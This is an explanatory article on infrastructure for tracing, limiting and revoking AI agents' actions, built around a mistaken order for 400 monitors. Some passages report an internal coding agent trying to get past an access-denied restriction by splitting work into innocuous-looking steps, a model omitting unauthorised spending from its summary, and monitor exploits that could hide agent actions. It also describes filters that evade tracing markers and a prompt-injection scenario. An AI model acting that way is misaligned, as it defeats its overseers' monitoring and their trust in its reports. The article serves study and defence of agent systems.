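# Infrastructure for tracing, stopping and undoing the actions of AI agents

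## What is agent infrastructure, and what is it meant to do?

Agent infrastructure is the set of technical systems and shared protocols outside AI agents that shape what agents can do to others and how people handle any resulting harm. It includes identifiers for agents, records of their activity, mechanisms for stopping them and procedures for reversing their actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed the concept and compared it to HTTPS, the protocol that secures traffic between browsers and websites and that online shopping depends on.

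An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through tools, websites or other software, with limited step-by-step direction. An agent can use a flight-booking site itself, whereas a chatbot affects the world only through the person who reads its answers. Agents can also work from loose instructions, unlike conventional software, which needs exact ones. This makes them useful but also makes their mistakes hard to predict.

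### How an agent acts, and for whom

Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, which developers call scaffolding or a harness, reads that text and carries out any command it contains. The command may be to query a database, send an email or call another company's API (application programming interface, a set of requests that one program can send to another). The software then returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. For most of these steps the agent needs a *credential*, meaning a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service.

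Suppose a firm needs 40 monitors. Its AI purchasing agent orders 400, pays the supplier a deposit of $8,000, changes the stock database and emails the warehouse. The error has now spread to several systems, and the firm controls only some of them.

The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and controls the machines or accounts it uses. The firm is also the operator if it runs the agent on its own servers, but not if it subscribes to a vendor's purchasing service. The supplier is a *counterparty*, which means any person, service or other agent that deals with the agent from outside. Another company may have trained the underlying model.

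The word "agent" can mean a product or one running copy of it. A vendor may sell the same purchasing agent to hundreds of firms, each of which may run several copies. An *agent instance* is one running copy, with its own user, tools, memory and history. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each instance as a distinct entity even when the specification is identical, and Chan and colleagues liken instances to the numbered processes of an operating system. A supplier that learns only which product placed an order can't tell whose order it was or which copy to block. An instance is also distinct from the machine it runs on. One chip may process requests from several instances at the same time, so cutting its power could stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

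### Signatures, tokens and logs

Much of what follows relies on a few ordinary tools of computer security.

A *digital signature* lets a reader check who approved a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, a short string that anyone with the public key can check against the message. The check fails if somebody changes 40 to 400 in an order after it is signed, but it can't detect that the agent wrote 400 by mistake before signing. A valid signature is evidence that someone with access to the private key, possibly a thief who copied it, signed exactly this message.

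An *access token* is a string of characters that a service issues after someone logs in or approves a request. Software then presents the token in place of a password. The issuer can limit a token to certain actions, such as reading the stock database without changing it, and can give it an expiry date. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, uses access tokens. A token is usually meaningful only to the service that accepts it, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, OAuth tokens cannot link an agent's activity at one counterparty to its activity at another. They also cannot link a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) to its parent.

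A *log* is a record of events, normally with the time of each and the account involved. An agent's log holds some or all of its inputs and outputs: the instructions, the commands, and the replies from tools. How much a log contains depends on who keeps it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observed that the operator can in principle record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool's provider has only the requests that reached that tool. The supplier's log therefore shows an order for 400 monitors, with nothing to indicate a mistake. The operator's log may also contain the original request for 40.

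*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how this split hampers an investigation. The harmed service has source accounts and network traffic, but these do not identify the company that supplies the model, or the session or account behind the agent. That company has logs that would identify the account, but it cannot efficiently use an outside report to find the right session among many concurrent ones. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but this did not by itself reveal whose agent was responsible. OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack.

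### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

Much of the research on making agents safe tries to change the agent's own behaviour by training it to follow instructions, writing better prompts or filtering its training data. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions. They compare them to driver training, and compare infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which change the road rather than the driver.

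Both road and agent infrastructure also vary in how much they depend on compliance, a difference the analogy's proposers do not dwell on. A red light stops only drivers who brake, while the kerb of a roundabout slows nearly everyone. Similarly, a notice asking agents to stay off a website works only if they comply, whereas a service can reject an expired token without the agent's cooperation.

In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan presented infrastructure as a backup plan in case developers fail to build well-behaved agents. Training may fail to carry over to situations that developers did not foresee, and competing companies may release agents before they are safe enough. But an agent has to act to do harm. To defraud someone, for example, it must reach the victim and arrange a transfer of money or account details, and the fraud fails if every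 party it needs refuses to deal with it. This defence depends on somebody recognising the agent and turning it away, and Chan named enforcement as an important open question.

A different argument for infrastructure applies even to an agent that does exactly what its user wants. The summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that when a user instructs an agent to break the law, alignment techniques cannot assure a counterparty that some human will answer for it. Obedience is part of the problem, because an obedient agent would follow the instruction. The supplier in the example has a milder version of this problem, since training the agent does not tell the supplier whom to invoice. This argument seems stronger because it does not depend on predicting how often training will fail.

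The two approaches can support each other. A certification scheme could warn other parties away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without HTTPS. The boundary between the approaches is also not entirely clear. Chan and colleagues count memory and scaffolding as parts of the agent, yet some software frameworks for building agents already include an *oversight layer*, which combines a monitor that flags an agent's actions with an interface where someone can approve, reject or stop them. It is often more informative to ask where the *enforcement point* is, meaning the place where a rule takes effect. This may be the agent's own software, the operator's servers or the counterparty's service.

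### Earlier versions of the idea

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer, the operator, the user and the airline could each have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the operator could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have declined to delegate the spending, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

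Shavit and colleagues concluded that at least one human entity, meaning a person, a company or another legal entity, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They wanted the parties to agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident one could identify who had departed from them. Their seven candidates were:

- evaluating whether the agent suits the task;
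- restricting its actions and requiring approval for some of them;
- setting sensible default behaviours;
- making its activity legible to the user, for instance through a ledger of actions;
- automatic monitoring;
- attributability;
- interruptibility.

The list includes both changes to the model, such as its default behavior, and systems around it. The authors added that these practices would not be enough to deal fully with the risks of AI systems at the time, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

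*Visibility into AI Agents* addressed the narrower problem, a few months later, of how to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can be done without logging, and Chan and colleagues compared it to a filter that deletes harmful messages as they arrive without storing the conversation. This matters to customers who do not want a provider to keep their data. Chan and colleagues looked first to operators to carry out these measures, since operators already handle an agent's inputs and outputs, but they acknowledged that this would miss people who run downloadable models on their own hardware. They also warned that if agents take over much of what people do, records about agents amount to records about their users, which a government or company could use for surveillance. An operator could pause a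 suspicious action under this scheme, but none of the three measures reversed a completed one.

### Attribution, interaction and response

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* extended the subject from observing agents to interacting with them and repairing the damage they cause. It groups agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution infrastructure ties actions, properties and other information to agents, users or other actors. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with the outside world, and response infrastructure detects and remedies harm.

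| Function | Feature | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions |
| | Certification | Lets others verify claims about an agent, and lets the issuer revoke them |
| | Agent IDs | Identify an agent instance and can carry further information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a service apart from other traffic |
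| | Oversight layers | Let someone intervene in an agent's actions |
| | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents common rules and systems for exchanging messages |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example by holding a payment in escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects accounts of harmful events and supports a reaction to them |
| | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent has done |

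Chan and colleagues illustrate the functions of agent infrastructure with an imaginary company in which agents do or assist with the operations, research and legal work. Human managers review the agents through oversight layers. Every agent has at least one human who can answer for its actions, and outsiders or a mediator can find out who that is. If an agent updates somebody's pay incorrectly, for example, a rollback reverses the change.

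The order for 400 monitors calls for the same functions on a smaller scale. Someone has to work out who is responsible for it, whether the firm, the operator, the company that trained the model, or the supplier that accepted an odd quantity without calling to check. They also have to establish whether anyone could have stopped the agent before the deposit left the account, or at least before the email went out, and which of the agent's four actions can still be undone.

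The 2025 paper is a research agenda. It offers analogies, use cases and open questions, but reports no experiment on whether the features work together. It does not cover diffuse effects such as unemployment or say which features deserve priority, though it notes that some are useful to a single adopter and others only once many parties recognise them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) accepts the three functions as a conceptual framework but objects that a platform's builders still have to work out which services would fulfil them.

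### How far the parts have come

By mid-2026, some of these functions were more developed than others. Practice had converged most on attribution, with developers and cloud providers increasingly giving agents their own identity credentials. Compliance was less consistent, and some popular agents ignored even robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may access. Shared protocols for interaction were emerging. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, Agent2Agent carries messages between agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol handles purchases. Response was less developed, as most tools for monitoring and oversight worked only inside individual systems, and common standards for the data that agents report about their own operation were just appearing.

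Although attribution leads, current tools may not settle who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes its own legal architecture, reviews current protocols and products for communication, identity and governance and reaches the preliminary conclusion that they do not close this legal attribution gap. A supplier could verify every credential attached to the monitor order and still not know who must pay for the 360 unwanted monitors.

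## How can an action be traced to an agent and to a responsible person?

To trace a harmful action, an investigator has to identify the agent instance that performed it, the operator that ran the instance and the principal the instance was acting for. A different organisation usually holds the evidence for each step, and one missing record can end the search. The supplier that received the order for 400 monitors may have little evidence beyond the order itself.

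Suppose the firm subscribes to a vendor's purchasing service, which makes the vendor the operator. An employee asks the purchasing agent for 40 monitors, and the agent starts a sub-agent to use the supplier's website. The supplier has to trace a web request back to the sub-agent, then to the purchasing agent, and then through the vendor's customer records to the firm and the employee.

### Why IP addresses and tokens lose the trail

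Every web request comes from an IP address, a number that lets the network deliver the reply. Chan and colleagues caution in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that addresses can change and that several users may share one. Agents can also switch addresses or send their traffic through proxies, machines that forward requests under their own addresses. *Who Owns This Agent?* concludes that an address identifies a hosting provider at best. The supplier would probably trace the address to a cloud company with many thousands of customers, one of which is the purchasing vendor.

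An access token is more specific, but the trail it leaves ends at the service that accepts it. If a sub-agent uses its parent's token, the service can't tell which of them acted, and if the sub-agent has its own token, the service can't tell that the two are related.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted in *IDs for AI Systems* that a service can cancel the token of an agent that floods it with requests, but the agent can carry on at other services, which have no way of knowing it is the same agent.

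### What an agent ID adds

One proposal is to give each instance of an AI agent an ID, which the agent's software would send with every request to a service. The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a string unique to that instance, and could join a code for the system to a code for the instance, as in "purchaser-v3:58121". The attributes are any further information about the instance, such as the operator's name, documentation of the model, past incidents or statements from a certifier.

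The most useful attribute for tracing is probably the link between an instance and the instances it creates. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run a phone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different operators, and each places calls through a telephone company that stores the sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, using a warrant to get the operators' logs if necessary. Such a link would also connect the sub-agent on the supplier's website to the purchasing agent.

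To rely on an ID, the recipient needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypting the connection, as most websites already do, protects against alteration, and a digital signature from the issuer protects against forgery. It is harder to stop someone from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to another agent. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests binding the ID cryptographically to each of the instance's outputs, much as C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from, binds claims about an image's origin to the image.

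This shows only that the ID is authentic. The recipient still has to trust the issuer, and even a trustworthy issuer can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues observed that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model.

Users can also break the parent links fairly easily by copying a conversation from one instance into a new one, which gets an ID with no connection to the old one. The operator could catch this by comparing the inputs of all of a user's instances, but it would have to read much more of what users write. Scammers can also choose an operator that issues no IDs, or run a model on their own hardware. The telephone company could refuse to connect any agent without an ID, but it would first have to recognise that the caller is an agent.

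The paper claims modest benefits for IDs. In the scam case, the police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, so IDs might only save time. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper recommends limited experiments, mostly where agents move money or contact people. It also says services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their requests.

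### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is working on a narrower part of the problem. Its Web Bot Auth group is developing a way for automated visitors to sign their requests, so that a website can check who runs each visitor. Without signatures, a website often relies on the user-agent header, a line of text that visiting software uses to name itself. Anybody can fake this header.

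The operator normally signs the requests. It creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory on its web domain. For each request, its software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the website's address and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires. The software adds the signature to the request's headers, along with a reference to the key and usually the location of the directory.

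The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. It rejects a request whose signature has expired or was made for a different site, and otherwise applies its rule for that operator. The expiry time limits how long someone who captures a signed request can reuse it. A site can also require each request to include a number that it will accept only once.

The supplier could use a valid signature to identify the vendor's domain, which is a much better lead than an IP address. The signature would not identify the firm or the sub-agent, because the vendor may sign every customer's requests with the same key. To trace the request further, the vendor could put an agent ID in the signed part of the request, or the supplier could send the vendor a copy and ask which instance made it.

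A signature covers only the parts of the request that the signer includes, and the basic scheme does not require including the body, which would normally contain the quantity. If the vendor wants its signature to cover an order of 400, its software also has to sign a cryptographic hash of the body.

### From an operator to a person

Identity binding connects an agent's ID or signed request to a person. Neither the ID nor the request has to contain anyone's name, and the person's identity need not be made public. A car's number plate works similarly: most passers-by can't tell from it whose car it is, but a registry connects the car to a person.

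Authenticating a person or company is often easier than linking that identity to what an agent does. Banks already have to verify their customers, and a vendor knows at least whose card pays for its service. But Chan and colleagues point out that some services identify their users only by a pseudonym, and that agents dealing directly with one another have no comparable system. It is also unclear how detailed the link should be. Tying an identity to every mouse click is probably infeasible, and they ask whether tying it to groups of actions would be better. A completed order might be a sensible unit.

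Several identities may be relevant to one action. The employee asked for the monitors, a manager may have had the job of reviewing the order, and the firm employs them both. An insurer may have agreed to cover the agent's mistakes. If these identities are recorded, the supplier knows whom to approach, and a court has some evidence that the agent was acting for the firm, though this doesn't establish who was at fault.

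The link is only as reliable as the account behind it. Criminals can open accounts with stolen documents, and users can lend an ID to somebody else. Chan and colleagues expect some users to hesitate to lend, since a borrower could damage the ID's reputation. But a would-be borrower could instead ask the holder to buy something for them, as adults buy alcohol for minors. Worse, an attacker's agent could pose as another user's, and that innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

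### Tracing an agent that has no ID

IDs, signatures and identity binding all require someone to have registered the agent or signed for it in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a method that needs no registration. It relies on many agents sending what they read to a model on another company's servers, which log it under an account.

An authorised party, such as an investigator, plants a marker called a canary in something the agent is likely to read, perhaps a chat reply or a web page. The agent's software passes the text to the model. The investigator notes the time and asks model vendors to search the sessions that were active around then. A vendor that finds the marker has identified the session and, through it, the account. Because each vendor searches its own sessions, the investigator sees no unrelated conversations.

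A *lexical marker* is a sequence of characters, such as a random code or a distinctive file name, that the vendor finds by exact matching. In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested these markers in chats generated with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Detection was close to 100%, with almost no false matches, when the text reached the model unchanged. After a second model paraphrased the text, only about a fifth of the markers survived. Ordinary processing can also destroy them, for instance when a voice agent mistranscribes a reference code or a web agent summarises a page before passing it on.

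A *semantic marker* is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure. For example, the caller might sound angry, or a page might have the layout of an online shop. Many of these properties survive rewording. The vendor looks for them with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each one. A single property would also match innocent sessions, since many ordinary callers are angry, so the investigator draws a secret set of *k* properties from a list of *n* and puts all of them in the content. The vendor reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of the *k*.

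The first version of the paper reported these results for semantic markers:

| Content | Planted (*k*) | Needed for a match (*m*) | Found, text unaltered | Found, text paraphrased | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated chats | 20 | 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | nearly 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | near zero |

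Only the hacking exercises involved a working agent. It ran on Qwen 3.5-9B and attempted 15 challenges in which it had to break into a practice website and recover a hidden string.

The exercises also tested how evading the search affects an agent's performance. The researchers put a filter between the websites and the agent and instructed the filter to remove lexical markers. The agent's success rate fell from 51% (23 of 45 attempts) to 9% (4 of 45), because the filter also removed things the agent needed. Even so, 77% of the markers in file names got through, compared with 50% of those in hidden form fields. These results support the paper's main argument that an operator can hide from the search only by making its agent worse at its job. However, the filter was a second copy of the same small model, and a more capable one might remove the markers and do less damage.

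Semantic markers are harder to target because the operator doesn't know which ones the investigator drew. If the investigator plants *k* properties and needs *m* of them for a match, the operator has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted ones to escape. Suppose the operator knows the full list of 30 properties and suppresses some of them in everything the agent reads. With five planted and three needed for a match, the paper's formula gives an operator that suppresses ten a 19% chance of escaping. Suppressing 15 raises this to 50%, and the operator has to suppress 28 to be certain.

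A filter that adapts to what it reads can prevent more matches than this calculation implies. The revised version of the paper includes a hacking test with seven planted properties, five of which were needed for a match. At one setting, the vendor found every marked session when there was no filter, 91% against a filter with no knowledge of the markers, and 56% against a better-informed one.

Search times look manageable, at least for lexical markers. The researchers timed searches of between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions, and search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching tokens, the word fragments in which a model receives text, was about twice as fast as searching characters. Because the vendor searches only a short window, search time depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of its archive. The benchmark did not cover semantic search, in which a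 classifier has to examine every session in the window.

False matches may be the larger problem. If 100,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1% would put about 1,000 unrelated sessions on the list. Even the web-page test, which found no false matches, is compatible with a true false-match rate of roughly one in 2,300. The researchers therefore present the output as a ranked list for a vendor's staff to review. The method also fails completely if the operator runs the model on its own hardware, and an investigator may struggle to guess where an agent will go next.

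The monitor order would be one of the easier cases to trace, because the supplier controls the pages that the sub-agent reads. Any unique string on those pages can serve as a lexical marker, including an ordinary order confirmation number. If the purchasing vendor rents its model from another company, that company could search for the number and find the purchasing vendor's account. The purchasing vendor would then have to find the customer.

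### Activity records and tampering

Each of these routes leads to a log that someone keeps. A useful entry for the monitor order would contain the time, the IDs of the instance and its parent, the account or token used, the full request, the reply, and any approval a person gave. The log should also keep entries in order and preserve the instructions the agent was working from.

IT Brief UK reported a case from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. An agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It split part of the work into small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic, but eventually switched to an approach that complied with the restriction. OpenAI then revised its developer prompt because the original wording had encouraged the behaviour. Someone reading isolated log entries could easily have missed the attempt, and without the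 prompt they would have missed part of the cause.

Whoever keeps a log can also change it. *Hash chaining* makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different result. The software calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

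Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, *h*ᵢ is the entry's fingerprint, and ‖ joins two strings. If somebody later changes 400 to 40 in entry 12, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored fingerprint with the new one causes a mismatch in entry 13, and so on to the end of the log.

The keeper of the log could still recalculate every fingerprint from entry 12 onwards. To prevent this, somebody else must hold a later fingerprint for comparison. For example, the vendor might send the latest fingerprint to its customers or an auditor every hour. Chaining also can't reveal an event that the vendor never recorded, or a false entry that it wrote at the time.

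An agent's own report is weaker evidence than a log, because the agent composes it like any other text and may leave something out. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research model had left unauthorised spending out of its summary. A payment service's own software records the charge when it processes the payment, regardless of what the agent reports. If the sub-agent reported only that it had ordered the monitors, the supplier's records would still contain the quantity and the $8,000 deposit.

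The service's log is not always neutral evidence, because a supplier that wants to keep the deposit has a reason to alter it. The supplier also knows nothing about the original request for 40. An investigator has stronger evidence with two logs from parties whose interests differ, or with a copy of the order that the vendor signed in full.

### How much activity the monitoring covers

Even a company that runs its own agents may not see everything they do. In the summer of 2026, the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research each sent one person to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of work, in which they had access to the company's internal code and the monitor's prompts and interviewed about a dozen researchers and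 engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, applies this range only to traffic through the Responses API, which software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, and gives a figure of 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

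IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had earlier put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That claim concerned coding agents, so the fairer comparison is with the 0.8% of Codex traffic that the evaluators considered ineligible, though the two figures may also differ in date or definition. The larger gap seems to be in agent traffic outside Codex.

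Eligible traffic is all the traffic that the monitoring system could cover, but the system may not have examined all of it. The evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. These gaps are less serious for an investigator, because traffic that no monitor examined may still have left entries in a log.

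OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They studied the system as it stood on and before July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

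### Tracing the order for 400 monitors

With signed requests, agent IDs and adequate logs, the supplier's inquiry could go as follows.

| Link | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the order to the vendor | The signature on the web request, in the supplier's log | The vendor does not sign its requests |
| From the vendor to the sub-agent | The agent ID, or the order number in the vendor's log | The vendor has deleted the log |
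| From the sub-agent to the purchasing agent | The parent link in the sub-agent's ID | The sub-agent ran with another operator that issues no IDs |
| From the purchasing agent to the firm | The vendor's customer account | Someone stole or borrowed the account |
| From the firm to the employee | The firm's login records and the original instruction | Several employees share one login |

The vendor's log may also show where the error arose. If the purchasing agent passed on a request for 40 and the sub-agent submitted 400, the error arose in the sub-agent, not in the employee's instruction. If the purchasing agent wrote 400, the vendor would look for the cause in that agent's instructions and in what it had read beforehand.

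The supplier needs someone who will discuss the order and, if necessary, pay for it, so it probably needs only the firm's name. The firm and the vendor can keep the employee's identity and the rest of the conversation to themselves.

### Privacy and the choice of targets

More complete tracing also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and the expression of new ideas, and make it easier to endanger people by publishing their private details. Even an ID that contains no name can have these effects. Services that see the same ID can compare records, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites, and a long-lived agent's activity may reveal a lot about its user. A government could also compel the operator to say which account an ID belongs to.

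Attackers could use the same information to choose their targets. A leaked activity log might show which supplier's website the firm's agent visits and that the agent pays $8,000 deposits without approval. An attacker could then place a *prompt injection* (text that an agent reads as an instruction) on that site, telling the agent to send its next deposit elsewhere. Without the log, the attacker would have to guess which agents are worth attacking and where to find them.

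A trusted intermediary could hold the buyer's identity and disclose it only under agreed conditions. Internet providers already do something similar when they identify a customer in response to a criminal investigation. The supplier would see that an intermediary had verified the buyer, but would learn the buyer's name only if the order led to a dispute. This protects the buyer from casual curiosity but concentrates many identities in one place, where thieves or governments may look for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should be able to request disclosure, and on what grounds.

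Operators can also limit what each party sees. A supplier might need to know only that the buyer is a registered company, while a regulator could obtain its name. Cryptographic methods can prove some such facts without revealing the underlying document. However, Chan and colleagues note that it may be difficult to stop a party that has learned a user's identity from sharing it.

An operator could give its agent a different identifier at each service. The services could then no longer compare records, but they would also lose the shared record of the agent's actions that was a main reason for having IDs. Presumably the operator or an intermediary would have to keep a list connecting the identifiers and consult it after an incident. Marker-based tracing avoids some of this difficulty because it requires no permanent public identifier, but it still depends on model vendors keeping logs that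 connect conversations to accounts.

*Personhood credentials* reveal the least about the person behind an agent. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person and gives them a credential, normally only one per person. The holder can then prove to a service that a person is behind an agent without disclosing which person. This would help a service limit how many accounts one person can open, and so resist Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many false identities to overwhelm a voting system or claim payments. It would help the supplier less, because the supplier would know that a real person was behind the order but not where to send the invoice.

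## How is an agent's authority granted, limited and taken back?

Tracing can show who was behind the order for 400 monitors, but only after the supplier has accepted it. Limits on the agent's authority might have prevented the order, and withdrawing that authority can prevent the next one. In most designs, the agent's authority is represented by an access token, which services check before carrying out a request. *Revocation* means declaring a credential, such as an access token, invalid before it expires.

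### From a login to a token

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to delegate authority with OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. Their scheme relies on an *identity provider*, the service that handles logins. Suppose the firm has an identity provider that the supplier also trusts. The steps would be:

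1. The employee logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token with information about the employee.
2. The employee, or the vendor's software in the background, registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent has its own token, which carries its agent ID.
3. The employee signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens and states the agent's *scope*, meaning the actions and resources it covers. It also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check for revocation.
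4. The agent presents the delegation token with its request to the supplier.
5. The supplier checks the signatures, the expiry time and the scope, and refuses the request if any of them fails.

In ordinary OAuth the provider issues the access token and the user only approves it, but the sequence is otherwise similar.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that existing OAuth tools work well when one organisation controls both the agent and everything it uses. A typical example is a company assistant that reads the company's own databases. The purchasing agent is a harder case because the vendor runs it, the firm owns the stock database, and neither controls the supplier.

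### Borrowed logins and separate credentials

The easiest way to give an agent access is to give it the employee's password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern, along with running agents on employees' computers under the employees' own accounts. The agent can then do everything the employee can, including things unrelated to ordering monitors. The supplier's log shows the employee placing the order. To withdraw the agent's access, the firm has to change the password and end any open sessions, which also interrupts the employee's work.

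A separate credential for the agent avoids these problems. In what South calls an on-behalf-of flow, the token identifies the user in one field and the agent in another. A service can then record both, give the agent fewer rights than the user, and revoke the agent's access without revoking the user's.

Many developers give agents an API key, a fixed string that may work for months. NIST points out that anyone who copies such a key can use it, that it usually gives access to the whole API, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a leak. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, adds protection by tying a token to a private key. The agent has to prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

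An agent that operates a web browser can bypass these controls because it uses the same pages as a person. South considers it nearly impossible for a service to tell the agent's actions from the user's. If the sub-agent logs in to the supplier's ordinary website as the employee, the supplier receives no delegation token and so has no scope to check.

Even a well-protected credential can give an agent too much authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers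 call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority.

### How much authority to grant

*Least privilege* is the principle of granting only the access that a task requires. To buy 40 monitors, the purchasing agent might need to read the supplier's catalogue, place one order for at most 40 units and update one entry in the stock database. An order for 400 would then fail, provided the supplier's software checks the quantity against the limit in the token. Traditional OAuth scopes are often too coarse for this, because a single scope may permit orders of any size. NIST names Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, as a way to express finer limits.

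South and colleagues distinguish *resource scoping*, which limits the databases, files and tools an agent can use, from *task scoping*, which limits the actions or workflows it may perform. Resource limits are easier to enforce because ordinary software can check each request against a list, whereas listing everything that "buy suitable monitors" permits is much harder. Resource limits also still hold if the agent misreads its instructions or someone tricks it, so South and colleagues recommend them as the foundation. A language model could translate a user's plain-language restrictions into formal rules, which the user would review before they took effect. This makes the rules easier to write, but the user still has to notice any mistake in the translation.

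The right scope may also be hard to know in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. An agent with a narrow token can't try another supplier if the first runs out of monitors, but giving it access to every supplier means it can make mistakes with all of them.

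One solution is to start with a narrow scope and let the agent ask for more. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol, sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. But an agent can make more requests than anyone could consider, and people who receive too many start approving them without reading. South gives the example of an agent that reallocates an advertising budget through hundreds of API calls in a few seconds. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, concludes that CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

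A policy could instead approve routine requests automatically and refer unusual ones to a person. This approach depends heavily on how "unusual" is defined, and South and colleagues warn that a misclassified request can let a critical operation through. For example, if the employee had asked for 40 monitors, a policy that checked orders against that request would probably stop an order for 400, but one that checked only the supplier's normal order sizes might let it through.

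### Three ways to withdraw authority

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a ten-minute token at 10:00, and the identity provider will renew it every ten minutes while the firm's grant remains in force. At 10:03 a manager notices the mistaken order and revokes the grant.

If the firm relies on expiry alone, the provider refuses the next renewal, but the current token works until 10:10. An agent that makes one request a second could make about 420 more requests before then. The delay can be up to ten minutes, and averages five if revocations come at random times. One-minute tokens would reduce the maximum to one minute but require ten times as many renewals.

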